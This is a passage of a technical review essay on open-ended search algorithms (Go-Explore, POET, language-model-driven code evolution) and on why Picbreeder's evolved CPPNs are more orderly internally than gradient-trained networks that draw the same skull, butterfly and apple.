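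| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |

Go-Explore beat the average human on all 11 games for which Ecoffet and colleagues trained a final network. It also beat the best earlier algorithm on ten of them and tied it on the other, where both reached the maximum score. Its performance depends heavily on how situations are defined. When the researchers defined situations in Montezuma's Revenge by room, position, level and keys instead of by coarse images, the mean score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

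Go-Explore was also tested on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that follows a gradient, found no reward in a billion frames. A method that gave extra reward for reaching rarely visited situations also found none. It defined situations the same way as Go-Explore and trained for 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used to explore. The networks trained on the routes Go-Explore found succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

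Go-Explore's results are strong evidence that a search can fail because it doesn't keep the stepping stones it finds. They aren't evidence for neuroevolution, because Go-Explore found its routes by taking random actions, without mutating any networks. It could also restore saved states, which is impossible in the physical world, although Ecoffet and colleagues built another version that uses a trained network to return to earlier states.

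### POET: inventing the problems as well

MAP-Elites and Go-Explore work on problems that someone has set, but the algorithm in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) creates problems while it solves them. The problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. A few numbers, such as the range of gap widths, describe each course. The walker's controller is a small neural network of fixed shape, with 24 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each and four outputs for the hips and knees.

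At each moment of the simulation, the walker earns

reward = 130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in body angle − 0.00035 × torque applied by the joints

and a fall costs it 100 points and ends the attempt. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with a total of at least 230.

POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. It then builds up a population of courses, each with its own walker, by repeating three operations:

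1. It creates new courses by randomly changing the numbers of courses whose walkers score at least 200. If the walker that starts on a new course scores below 50 or above 300, POET rejects the course as too hard or too easy. It gives priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones, and retires the oldest when the population is full.
2. It trains each walker on its own course with evolution strategies, the method that Conti and colleagues used for their humanoid.
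3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor outscores the resident, either at once or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one POET run, the walker on flat ground learned to move forward without standing up properly. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET copied the upright walker back to the flat course at iteration 1,175, and it reached a score of 349 after more training there. The original walker, given the same amount of training without any transfers, reached 309 and never stood up.

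### Could direct training have solved the same courses?

Wang and colleagues tried to train new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved, using the same evolution strategies. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on a course with high stumps, all far below the pass mark of 230. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

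A stronger test used a hand-made curriculum. A walker began on flat ground, and each time it did well enough, the obstacles became slightly more like those on the target course. Wang and colleagues tried this on 18 courses from three POET runs, with five attempts per course. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and the courses it descended from. The curriculum often succeeded at the lowest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two higher ones. When they ran POET without transfers, it solved no courses at the highest level.

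Transfer matters, but less often than the first experiments suggested. In those experiments, about half of the attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) made the test for replacement stricter, and the share fell to 22 per cent. POET still produced courses as varied and difficult as before, with about 80 per cent of the computation it had needed earlier, so many of the earlier replacements were probably due to lucky scores.

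The 2020 version also used CPPNs to generate the ground, which allowed far more varied landscapes. It measured how new a course was by how much the ranking of existing walkers changed from earlier courses. For example, a walker that holds one leg up wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but may rank first among high stumps. This measure doesn't need a list of obstacle types.

The researchers then picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs, and attempted each with both evolution strategies and PPO, directly and through a curriculum. They made 300 attempts in total, each with as much computation as POET had used on that course and its ancestors. Both methods could solve early courses, but neither could solve any of the late ones directly, and the curriculum also did much worse than POET on those. Because PPO follows a gradient, these results are more direct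 evidence about gradient methods than the maze experiments are.

However, the comparison favours POET in two ways. First, every test course came from the set that POET had already solved, and there may be other courses that direct training can solve and POET would never reach. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular target. Second, the budgets left out the branches of the search that didn't lead to the target, even though POET had to explore them without knowing which would be useful. Those branches did produce solutions to other courses, though.

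POET trains every walker to maximize a reward for moving forward efficiently, and only the choice of problems is open-ended. The same training method fails on a hard course when it starts from scratch but succeeds when it starts with a walker that has learned something useful on another course. POET therefore supports the claim that unplanned stepping stones can lead to solutions that direct training misses, but it doesn't show that objectives are harmful at every level of a search.

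The experiments offer little support for the claim about better-organised networks. All the controllers had the same fixed shape, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their inner workings. They tested each walker on the first 80 courses of one run and found that the walkers were specialists, often failing even on courses created before their own.

### When a language model proposes the changes

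POET makes its changes at random. In 2022, Lehman and others showed that a language model trained on code could propose the changes instead, and *DEI* (2026) describes rapid growth in such methods since then. The best known is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which uses language models to rewrite promising programs and scores the results with an automatic test that the user supplies. It stores the better programs in a database, which may use MAP-Elites to preserve variety (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). AlphaEvolve has improved on known solutions to several mathematical problems, but it works towards a fixed score.

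*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, 2025) gives weaker candidates more of a chance. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent repeatedly rewrites that program, while the language model stays the same. Every version that can still edit code enters an archive, and any of them can become a parent, though versions with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. Performance dropped twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent.

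Without the archive, when each new version replaced the last, the agent made very little progress on SWE-bench. That is a harsh comparison, because one bad change then handicaps every later version. When Zhang and colleagues kept the archive but always chose the top scorer as the parent, the agent reached 39.7 per cent, about two thirds of the full improvement. So sometimes choosing weaker versions as parents helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on it. The system's successor in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose improvements.

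Other systems give mixed evidence on the value of variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that MAP-Elites was a key factor in beating AlphaEvolve's results. In *LEMCA* (2026), which designs robot controllers, a search that kept refining its best design got stuck in dead ends that a population of designs escaped. But in *LEVI* (2026), the version with the most varied archive filled it with low-scoring programs.

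Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the evolutionary machinery was needed. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. In the first simple method, they asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best one. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four problems. In the second, they showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring the better ones, and this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts are unreliable, but its elaborate selection brought no clear advantage.

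How people stated the problem mattered more than which method they used. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method Gideoni and colleagues tested reached the same value. After the researchers restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. They call this a "confined form of open-endedness", since the system can't change the part of the problem that matters most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) likewise describes experts spending many months adjusting the goals and scores they gave AlphaEvolve.

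The language models that propose the changes were themselves trained by gradient descent, mostly on human writing. This training makes their proposals much better than random mutations, but it can also narrow the search. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), a search for better neural network designs quickly stagnated when a language model rewrote the designs directly. Giving the model a smaller role in planning the changes slowed early progress but led to larger gains later. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the abilities of the underlying model limit their system.

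These systems therefore can't show that evolution succeeds without gradient descent. They also mostly evolve programs, so they provide little evidence on whether evolution would organise a network's weights better than gradient descent does.

### Does any artificial system keep on inventing?

Russell Standish observed in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that artificial-life systems such as Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". The 2019 editorial *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* still judged such models unable to match biology's degree of open-endedness.

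More recent systems level off too. *CVEvolve* (2026) compared its method with two other systems driven by language models, whose scores had stopped improving by 500 and 300 rounds. Better programs existed, since CVEvolve found one with about half the error of the best program from either system.

Wang and colleagues measured whether POET keeps producing new challenges by counting the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that POET later solved. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In the 2020 version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000.

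Wang and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the world the algorithm explores rather than from the algorithm itself. The original POET could vary only a few types of obstacle, and eventually ran out of new combinations. The longer-lasting run fits this explanation, but the researchers had changed both the algorithm and the encoding of the courses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. They expect the new version to run out eventually too, because a two-legged walker can cross only so many kinds of ground.

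Another reply is that some artificial systems already count as open-ended under a suitable definition. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) requires a system to run for longer without repeating than an isolated system of the same kind would be expected to, and to behave in ways that such an isolated system never does. Some cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple rules, meet both conditions if their rules can change over time. But a system can meet both without producing anything useful or interesting, so this doesn't answer the complaint that artificial systems stop producing anything that matters.

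Researchers still have no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes novelties that an existing description of the system can cover from those that require a new concept, as winged flight may have done. Even the 2020 version of POET seems to produce only the first kind, since each new course changes the shape of the ground but keeps the same walker.

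## What differs inside two networks that draw the same picture?

Novelty search, Go-Explore and POET test what a search can reach. The skull comparison examines how the finished network produces a picture that gradient descent reaches without difficulty. Kumar and colleagues made the comparison for three Picbreeder pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

A CPPN's picture shows its output for every input, so two CPPNs that draw identical skulls have identical outputs and can differ only internally.

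### Giving both networks the same shape

A network grown by NEAT is awkward to train because its connections can skip many layers and most pairs of neurons aren't connected. When Kumar and colleagues kept the wiring of the evolved skull network, replaced its weights with random ones and ran gradient descent, all three runs got stuck and failed to reproduce the picture.

They therefore rebuilt each evolved network in a more standard shape, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer and from nowhere else. The conversion, which they call layerization, works like this:

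1. Sort the neurons into layers, so that each one comes after all the neurons that feed it.
2. For each neuron, find the last layer that still needs its value.
3. Wherever a value has to skip layers, add neurons that pass it on unchanged from one layer to the next.
4. Make the layers just large enough to hold all of these neurons, copy the evolved weights across, and set every connection that evolution never made to zero.

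If neuron A is in layer 1 and feeds both a neuron in layer 2 and the output in layer 4, the converted network needs a copy of A in layer 2 and another in layer 3. A connects to the first copy, and the first copy connects to the second, each with a weight of 1. Copying a value doesn't alter it, so the converted network draws the same picture. Büdenbender described this procedure in a 2021 thesis, and Kumar and his co-authors later reinvented it independently.

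The conversion gives gradient descent a network shape in which an orderly solution exists, because the evolved weights are one possible setting. To train a counterpart to each evolved network, Kumar and colleagues kept its shape and activation functions, drew all the weights at random and trained for 100,000 steps. The target was a 256 by 256 picture and the loss was the mean squared error. Every step used all 65,536 pixels, so the gradient was exact and the training wasn't stochastic in the usual sense, although they call it conventional SGD. The loss fell smoothly for all three pictures, and the trained skull looks the same as the evolved one.

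The gradient-descent network was trained on every pixel of the skull, so missing data cannot explain its disorder.

### What the hidden neurons draw

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some neurons draw the outline of the skull, and others draw the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The skull isn't perfectly symmetric, but the same weights hold most of the information for both sides. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the human body, whose DNA doesn't describe the left and right arms separately, even though the heart is on one side.

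They found symmetry only in their trained network's finished picture, not in any of the 12 layers before the output. The hidden neurons produce irregular, finely detailed patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

The evolved network also has far fewer distinct patterns. Only 24 of its neurons produce a pattern that no earlier layer contains, and the others are mostly copies added by the conversion. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trained network began with many more patterns. Evolution grew a small network, which the conversion padded with copies and zeros. The random restart turned all of that padding into working neurons with their own weights, and the trained network's loss did not reward removing any of the extra patterns.

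The missing symmetry is better evidence, because the trained network had the same activation functions available and one of its inputs, the distance from the centre, is already symmetric. The target image also showed the symmetry in tens of thousands of pixels.

The butterfly gives a similar result. The evolved network is symmetric from early on and specifies each feature once. The trained network builds the left and right wings separately, a clear case of fracture. Sheppard and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 50,000 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, and again got irregular, asymmetric neurons. This makes the result more reliable, although the two papers are not fully independent because Lehman and Stanley worked on both.

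The apple is a better example of entanglement. Its evolved network draws the stem and the body separately in the early layers and combines them later. In the trained network, nearly every neuron contributes to the whole picture, and no group of neurons clearly belongs to the stem, the body or the background.

### Changing one weight at a time

The pictures of the neurons show how a network builds its output. Kumar and colleagues used weight sweeps to see how that output changes as a single weight varies. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side without disturbing the fruit.

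Sweeping weights in the trained skull network distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry haphazardly. In the trained apple network, the weights that change the apple's size also change the stem, and a weight that changes the background colour also changes the stem's colour. Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Clune had published sweeps of Picbreeder networks in 2018, so the controls in the evolved networks were already known. The comparison with trained networks that draw the same pictures was new.

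The missing symmetry counts more against the trained network than the missing mouth control does. Symmetry is visible in the target, and the trained network reproduced it without using it internally. Drawing one skull requires no mouth control, and the evolved network may have inherited its own from ancestors that drew many other pictures. A fairer test of mouth control would train one network on several skulls with different expressions. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as future work.

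### The same difference in two formulas

A much smaller example shows why identical outputs can hide a difference that matters later. Suppose the task is to output |x|, the size of a number without its sign. A unified network could compute

y = w|x|

and a fractured one could compute

y = a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0)

where max(x, 0) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight a handles positive numbers, and b handles negative ones. With all the weights at 1, the two networks agree for every x. The table shows what they output for −2 and 2 before and after two kinds of change.

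| | Unified, x = −2 | Unified, x = 2 | Fractured, x = −2 | Fractured, x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w or a raised to 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Retrained to output 2x, using positive x only | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The middle row shows a weight sweep, in which the unified network stays symmetric and the fractured one becomes lopsided. In the last row, both networks learn a new rule from positive examples alone. The unified network applies the rule to negative numbers too, because it has only one weight to change. In the fractured network, the part that handles negative numbers outputs zero for every training example, so the slope for b is zero and b stays at 1.

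Would gradient descent choose the unified solution if both were available? A network that contains both routes computes

y = w|x| + a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0)

If the training examples are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the summed squared error is

loss = 5(w + a − 1)² + 5(w + b − 1)²

This is zero whenever a and b both equal 1 − w. The unified solution (w = 1, a = b = 0), the fractured one (w = 0, a = b = 1) and every mixture in between are therefore all perfect. The slopes are zero at all of these points, so they don't move training from one to another. Sheppard and colleagues call ordinary losses "underspecified" because they require the network to fit the data but not to do so in a regular way.

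The starting weights then determine which solution training finds. In this network, the slope for w always equals the sum of the slopes for a and b, so w − a − b never changes during training. Starting from w = −0.5, a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, gradient descent ends at about w = 0.17 and a = b = 0.83, a mostly fractured solution. If all three weights start at 0, it ends at w = 2/3 and a = b = 1/3. The output is perfectly symmetric in both cases, but the shared route produces only part of it.

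The example with three weights shows that gradient descent can settle on a fractured solution when an equally accurate unified one is available, even without getting stuck or running out of data. A large network may behave differently.

Which network is "better organised" also depends on what comes next. Suppose the new rule applied only to positive numbers, and negative ones should still give |x|. After the same retraining, the fractured network would be right everywhere and the unified one would be wrong for every negative number. Sharing a weight helps when the regularity continues to hold. For faces it usually does, but a network that could only close both of a skull's eyes together would be a poor basis for drawing a wink.

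### Could the order be there in another form?

The most technical objection is that pictures of individual neurons may be the wrong thing to look at, because a layer can spread information across its neurons in many ways. Suppose s and t are two tidy patterns, and one neuron carries s + t while another carries s − t. Both neurons would look muddled, yet the next layer could recover s by adding them and halving the result. The tidy patterns would be visible in a different basis, meaning a different set of axes for describing the same activity. The trained skull network might therefore be as orderly as the evolved one, even though its individual neurons look like a patchwork.

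Kumar and colleagues think this is unlikely because the trained neurons contain so much fine, irregular detail, and they tested it in two ways. They first used principal component analysis, which replaces the neurons of a layer with combinations of them, ordered by how much of the layer's variation each one accounts for. The resulting pictures were slightly tidier than the original neurons' but much less orderly than the evolved network's. This test settles little by itself, because principal components are only one of infinitely many bases, as they acknowledge, and the combination that varies most need not be the most meaningful.

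The second test doesn't depend on finding the right basis. The researchers chose a layer at random, picked a column of its weight matrix, and changed all the weights in that column together in random proportions, which is equivalent to sweeping a single weight after rotating the layer's axes at random. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, and the trained one still produced distortions. The paper shows these sweeps for only one of the three pictures, which is the skull according to the text but the butterfly according to the caption.

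If the trained network had a hidden basis in which every control kept the picture symmetric, a random mixture of those controls would keep it symmetric too, at least for small changes. So the random sweeps are strong evidence against such a basis. They are weaker evidence against a basis in which a few controls keep the picture symmetric and many don't, because a random mixture would nearly always include some that don't.

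### Unusual functions and unusual wiring

Gradient descent might handle a CPPN's mixture of activation functions badly, so Kumar and colleagues trained ordinary networks on all three pictures, with ReLU in every neuron. ReLU is the function max(x, 0) from the example above and is common in deep learning. In the skull network, recognisable skull shapes appeared in the hidden neurons, but they were overlaid with erratic fine detail that cancelled out only at the end. The butterfly and apple networks were disorganised too.

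So the unusual functions don't cause the disorder. However, Picbreeder never bred ReLU networks, so the ReLU runs have no evolved counterpart. They can't show whether an orderly ReLU network of similar size exists for these pictures, or what it would look like.

The wiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The evolved skull network is sparse, while its trained counterpart began with every possible connection between neighbouring layers. Part of the difference between them could come from that starting point rather than from how the search proceeded. The three gradient descent runs on the evolved network's sparse wiring do little to settle this. None of them learned to draw the skull, so they provide little evidence of how gradient descent would organise a skull it had learned to draw.

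Do, Shah and colleagues, a separate group, later had more success in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026). They started from a layered Picbreeder network, kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode its wiring, set the remaining weights at random and trained them. With suitable settings, Adam produced partly orderly networks in which many hidden patterns were symmetric. The result was fragile, and training never reached the evolved solution.

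Sparse wiring therefore seems to account for some of the order, but not all of it. This is consistent with the claim that Picbreeder produced a better-organised network, because Picbreeder produced the wiring as well as the weights. But it makes the disorder harder to attribute to gradient descent alone. We can't tell how much the wiring, the search method and the presence of a target each contribute from a comparison that changes all three at once.

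### Three pictures and a selection of sweeps

The comparison covers only three of Picbreeder's thousands of pictures, and they aren't a random sample. All three show something recognisable. Earlier work had found Picbreeder networks with meaningful controls, including one for the size of an apple and another for the angle of its stem.

The skull alone proves that two networks can produce the same output and be organised very differently. Three examples are too few to establish how often breeding on Picbreeder leads to orderly networks. For that, Kumar and colleagues rely on the 2018 study, which they say found such controls to be commonplace. Three small networks are also too few to establish that gradient descent tends towards fracture in general. The ReLU runs and the repeat of the butterfly add networks but no new pictures, so they show that the result holds under different training conditions,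 but not whether it holds for other pictures.

The choice of sweeps raises a similar worry, because a few attractive examples could misrepresent a network with hundreds of weights. Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps that showed both kinds of network at their best while staying representative of the majority. They also published every sweep for all three pictures, evolved and trained, so readers can look for evolved weights that wreck the skull or a trained weight that opens the mouth cleanly. One such trained weight would refute the paper's claim that all the weights in the trained skull give meaningless distortions.

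### Judging order by eye

All of these comparisons depend on someone judging which pictures are orderly. This is a minor problem for symmetry, which anyone can check by laying a picture over its mirror image, but a bigger one for judgements such as "meaningful" and "patchwork". People find a change meaningful if it matches the parts they divide a face into, and a network could divide a skull in some other useful way that no one would recognise. Do and colleagues used an AI model instead of a person to judge whether each altered picture still shows a skull, but that model also learned its categories from people.

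On The Jim Rutt Show, Stanley describes critics who accept that the trained networks look terrible but suspect that the apparent mess works well for reasons nobody yet understands. He finds this completely implausible. He argues that keeping separate things separate is valuable throughout engineering and biology, and that anyone who thinks entanglement is an advantage should explain how. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims that entanglement helps, but it doesn't answer a critic who says only that a network may be well organised in a way its pictures don't show.

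Sheppard and colleagues are more cautious, writing that researchers don't yet understand good representation well enough to distinguish a fractured network from one whose representation is "alien but nevertheless high-quality". For the skull, the sweeps narrow the possibilities considerably, because any hidden order the trained network may have doesn't keep the face symmetric when a weight changes.

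## Which part of Picbreeder produced the orderly networks?

Picbreeder and the training run that copied its skull image differ in at least four ways. The site as a whole had no target, its networks changed by mutation and crossover instead of gradient descent, they started tiny and grew, and people chose which ones survived. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain why the evolved skull's network is symmetric from its early layers on. Several experiments vary some of these factors, although most had other purposes.

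### Evolving the skull on purpose

Woolley and Stanley kept the evolution and took away the people. They picked six pictures from Picbreeder, including the skull and the butterfly, and set the site's own version of NEAT to reproduce each one as a target. A program did the selecting. It compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of every pixel, at 128 by 128 pixels, and on the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features had the value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference counted as

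d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

and a candidate's fitness was 1 minus the square of the average difference. A run succeeded if fitness rose above 0.75, which Woolley and Stanley equate with an average error of 5.75 per cent. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 where Picbreeder had shown 15.

| Target | Successful runs | Median generations | Generations on Picbreeder | Mean connections | Connections on Picbreeder |
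|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 of 20 | 965 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 2,320 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp (abstract) | 0 of 20 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

NEAT, the algorithm that produced the skull, could not reproduce it when the skull was set as the target. When NEAT did match a target image, it used more connections than the original network. Woolley and Stanley attribute the extra connections to how fitness is measured. Any small addition to the network that makes one part of the picture more like the target raises fitness, so these additions accumulate. Kumar and colleagues take this result as a hint that the lack of an objective matters more than NEAT does.

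The hint is weaker than it looks in the table. The simple pattern was a random picture from Picbreeder's first generation, drawn by a network with a single hidden neuron. Every line on the site began at that size, so a run that missed the pattern at the start was likely to end up larger. The successful crescent runs lasted thousands of generations, compared with 12 for the original, so NEAT had far longer to add structure. The warp took only five generations on Picbreeder, and the failed attempts that Woolley and Stanley show also ended up larger than the original, with 17 to 26 connections against 12. For the two most complex pictures, the failed networks they show are smaller than the originals, with 22 to 29 connections against 57 for the skull and 23 to 34 against 75 for the butterfly. Woolley and Stanley measured only size, and nobody examined the hidden neurons of the successful runs,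 so we can't tell whether the larger crescents were fractured or merely cluttered.

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the runs failed because the program compared pictures badly. They supplied the correct wiring for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the five weights, and 19 of 20 runs then succeeded, with a median of 135 generations. They also argue that a better comparison would have made the results worse. The person who bred the original eye passed through about seven generations of pictures that looked nothing like an eye, and a search using an accurate measure of resemblance would have discarded them all.

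A harder problem is that the skull became a target only after someone found it. If Picbreeder started again with new visitors, it would almost certainly not produce that skull either. The 20 failures show that a particular complicated picture is very hard to produce, but not that people without a target would have produced it more often. Woolley and Stanley largely accept this, and suggest judging an evolutionary algorithm by the range of things it produces instead of by whether it can repeat one of them.

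Keeping only the closest matches may also do more harm than having a target. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret proposed in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* (2019) that algorithms like MAP-Elites would do better. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) describes their argument that poor but novel solutions survive long enough for the search to build on them, which keeps it from settling too early. According to Earle and colleagues, this kind of exploration helps when the targets are Picbreeder images. If so, a target does less harm when the search also keeps networks whose images don't resemble it.

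Neither evolution nor growth from a small start guarantees a compact network, since these runs had both and their networks still weren't compact. We still don't know whether the networks also lacked inner order.

### Symmetry before the skull

Kumar and colleagues explain the skull's organisation mainly by the order in which its features appeared. In its ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared by chance between generations 20 and 36, long before there was a skull. A face with eyes and a mouth came next, and the skull developed from the face. They compare this to the two-sided body plan that appeared in flatworms, which many later animals inherited.

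Why would a later neuron inherit symmetry? Of a CPPN's inputs, only x differs between a point and its mirror image. The height y, the distance from the centre d and the constant bias are the same on both sides. Suppose one neuron applies the Gaussian to x, which gives a symmetric pattern h, and a mutation adds a neuron after it that computes

sin(3h + 2y)

The values of h and y are the same at a point and its mirror image, so the new neuron's output is too. Changing the 3 and the 2 doesn't affect this. If every route from x to the output passes through h, the whole picture is symmetric, whatever the other weights are.

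Most of NEAT's mutations preserve this arrangement. Changing a weight after h can't break the symmetry. Splitting a connection that leaves h creates a neuron whose only input is h, so its pattern is also symmetric. Only a connection that brings in x by another route breaks the symmetry, and if its weight is small, the effect is slight. For example, a neuron computing sin(3h + 2y + 0.1x) draws a pattern that is a little lopsided, like the skull.

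In the network that gradient descent trained, every neuron in the first layer receives all the inputs. A Gaussian neuron there applies its curve to

wx + vy + ud + b

and if w isn't zero, the result is symmetric only when v, u and b are all exactly zero. Random starting weights practically never are, and nothing in the loss pushes them there. A later layer could still restore the symmetry by adding two neurons that are mirror images of each other, but the two would need matching weights. In a grown network, every connection that evolution has not yet added is a weight of exactly zero, at no cost. This gives growth a role of its own, apart from goals and taste, and it fits the partial order that Do and colleagues got from gradient descent when they started it on Picbreeder's sparse wiring.

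The order in which a network learns things also matters, because repairing a fractured network is harder than never fracturing it. If a network first learns the two sides of a face separately, later training has to merge two sets of weights that already work into one representation of both sides. In the small network that computed |x| by separate routes, merging the routes would not have lowered the loss. Kumar and colleagues expect such repairs to take a great deal of data or computation, if they are possible at all.

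The inheritance of symmetry follows from arithmetic, but there is much less evidence that the order of breeding made the networks orderly. The ancestry of one skull, and a similar pattern in the butterfly's ancestry, show that symmetry was there to inherit. They don't show that a skull bred in a different order would have been disorganised. Kumar and colleagues describe NEAT's importance as poorly understood, and leave open whether an unusual form of gradient descent could follow the same path.

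### Order under a fixed goal

Evolution with an objective can also produce well-separated networks if something besides the objective favours them. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to report whether both halves of a retina contain an object, a task Mouret and Clune later used to test MAP-Elites. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured a low wiring cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Wiring cost was considered in only a quarter of the comparisons, so accuracy remained the stronger pressure.

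After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues measured modularity with Q, a standard score that compares the number of connections inside the modules with the number expected from random wiring.

| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and low wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

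The networks evolved with a wiring cost were more modular, performed better at the task, and adapted faster when the task changed. Clune and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Replacing the wiring cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so adding just any second criterion wasn't enough. Making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one didn't produce modular networks either. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that the same kind of cost also leads evolution to arrange modules in a hierarchy.

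Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks and found perfect scores at both high and low modularity. This helps explain why selecting for accuracy alone did so little, since it did not favor modular networks over equally accurate ones that were less modular. Sheppard and colleagues think the losses used in gradient descent have the same limitation.

A changing goal can have a similar effect. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks while switching between goals made from the same parts. For example, a network might have to report whether both halves of the retina contain an object, and some generations later whether either half does. Parter, Kashtan and Alon summarise the outcome in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). Under switching goals, the networks developed a module for each sub-goal and quickly rewired the links between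 modules at each switch. Under a constant goal they usually weren't modular, and even a network that began with modules soon lost them, because connections evolved that cut across the modules and raised fitness.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, and used it to suggest why switching goals can also speed up evolution (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009). But the goals have to switch often enough. In Clune and colleagues' comparison, penalizing wiring under a constant goal produced about as much modularity as switching goals did at their best, and more when the switches were slow. Combining the two produced the most. Modules can also evolve without switching goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), they arise because one network has to produce new patterns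 of activity while preserving its old ones.

These results count against any strong claim that an objective prevents order. However, they don't fully apply to the skull, because modularity is only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by a unified factored representation. Q measures how connections cluster, so a network with two separate modules that each perform the same calculation would score well and still be fractured. The retina experiments therefore provide evidence about whether networks separate different functions, but little about whether they avoid duplicating the same one.

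Picbreeder had no wiring cost, but it may have had something like changing goals. A visitor who bred a dish, another who saw a face in it and a third who wanted a skull each had a goal for a while. The site can therefore be seen as having a long series of goals instead of none, and the pictures in the series often shared features such as symmetry or a central shape. Given Kashtan and Alon's result, we would then expect reusable parts in the networks. This is a guess, since nobody has measured how often the goals on Picbreeder changed or how much they had in common. If it is right, a series of goals fixed in advance might also produce order, without open-ended search.

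### People who like symmetry

Visitors to Picbreeder judged only the pictures, but their taste could still have shaped the networks' wiring. Kumar and colleagues cite research that links human ideas of beauty to symmetry and other regularities, so a visitor who saw one symmetric blob among 15 pictures was probably more likely to keep it. The part of its network that made it symmetric then became the base for every later picture bred from it. Symmetry may therefore have appeared early in the skull's ancestry as much because of the visitors' choices as because there was no target.

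Visitors can also select for orderly networks indirectly, by judging their offspring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visitor sees 15 offspring per generation and continues only with symmetric pictures. If half of all mutations to an orderly network preserve its symmetry, at least one offspring will almost certainly be symmetric in every generation. If only one in 20 mutations to a fractured network does so, the chance of getting at least one symmetric picture is about 54 per cent per generation, and about four in a million for 20 generations in a row. A real visitor could ask for new offspring, but would still tend to abandon a network that produced mostly spoiled pictures, without ever seeing why it did.

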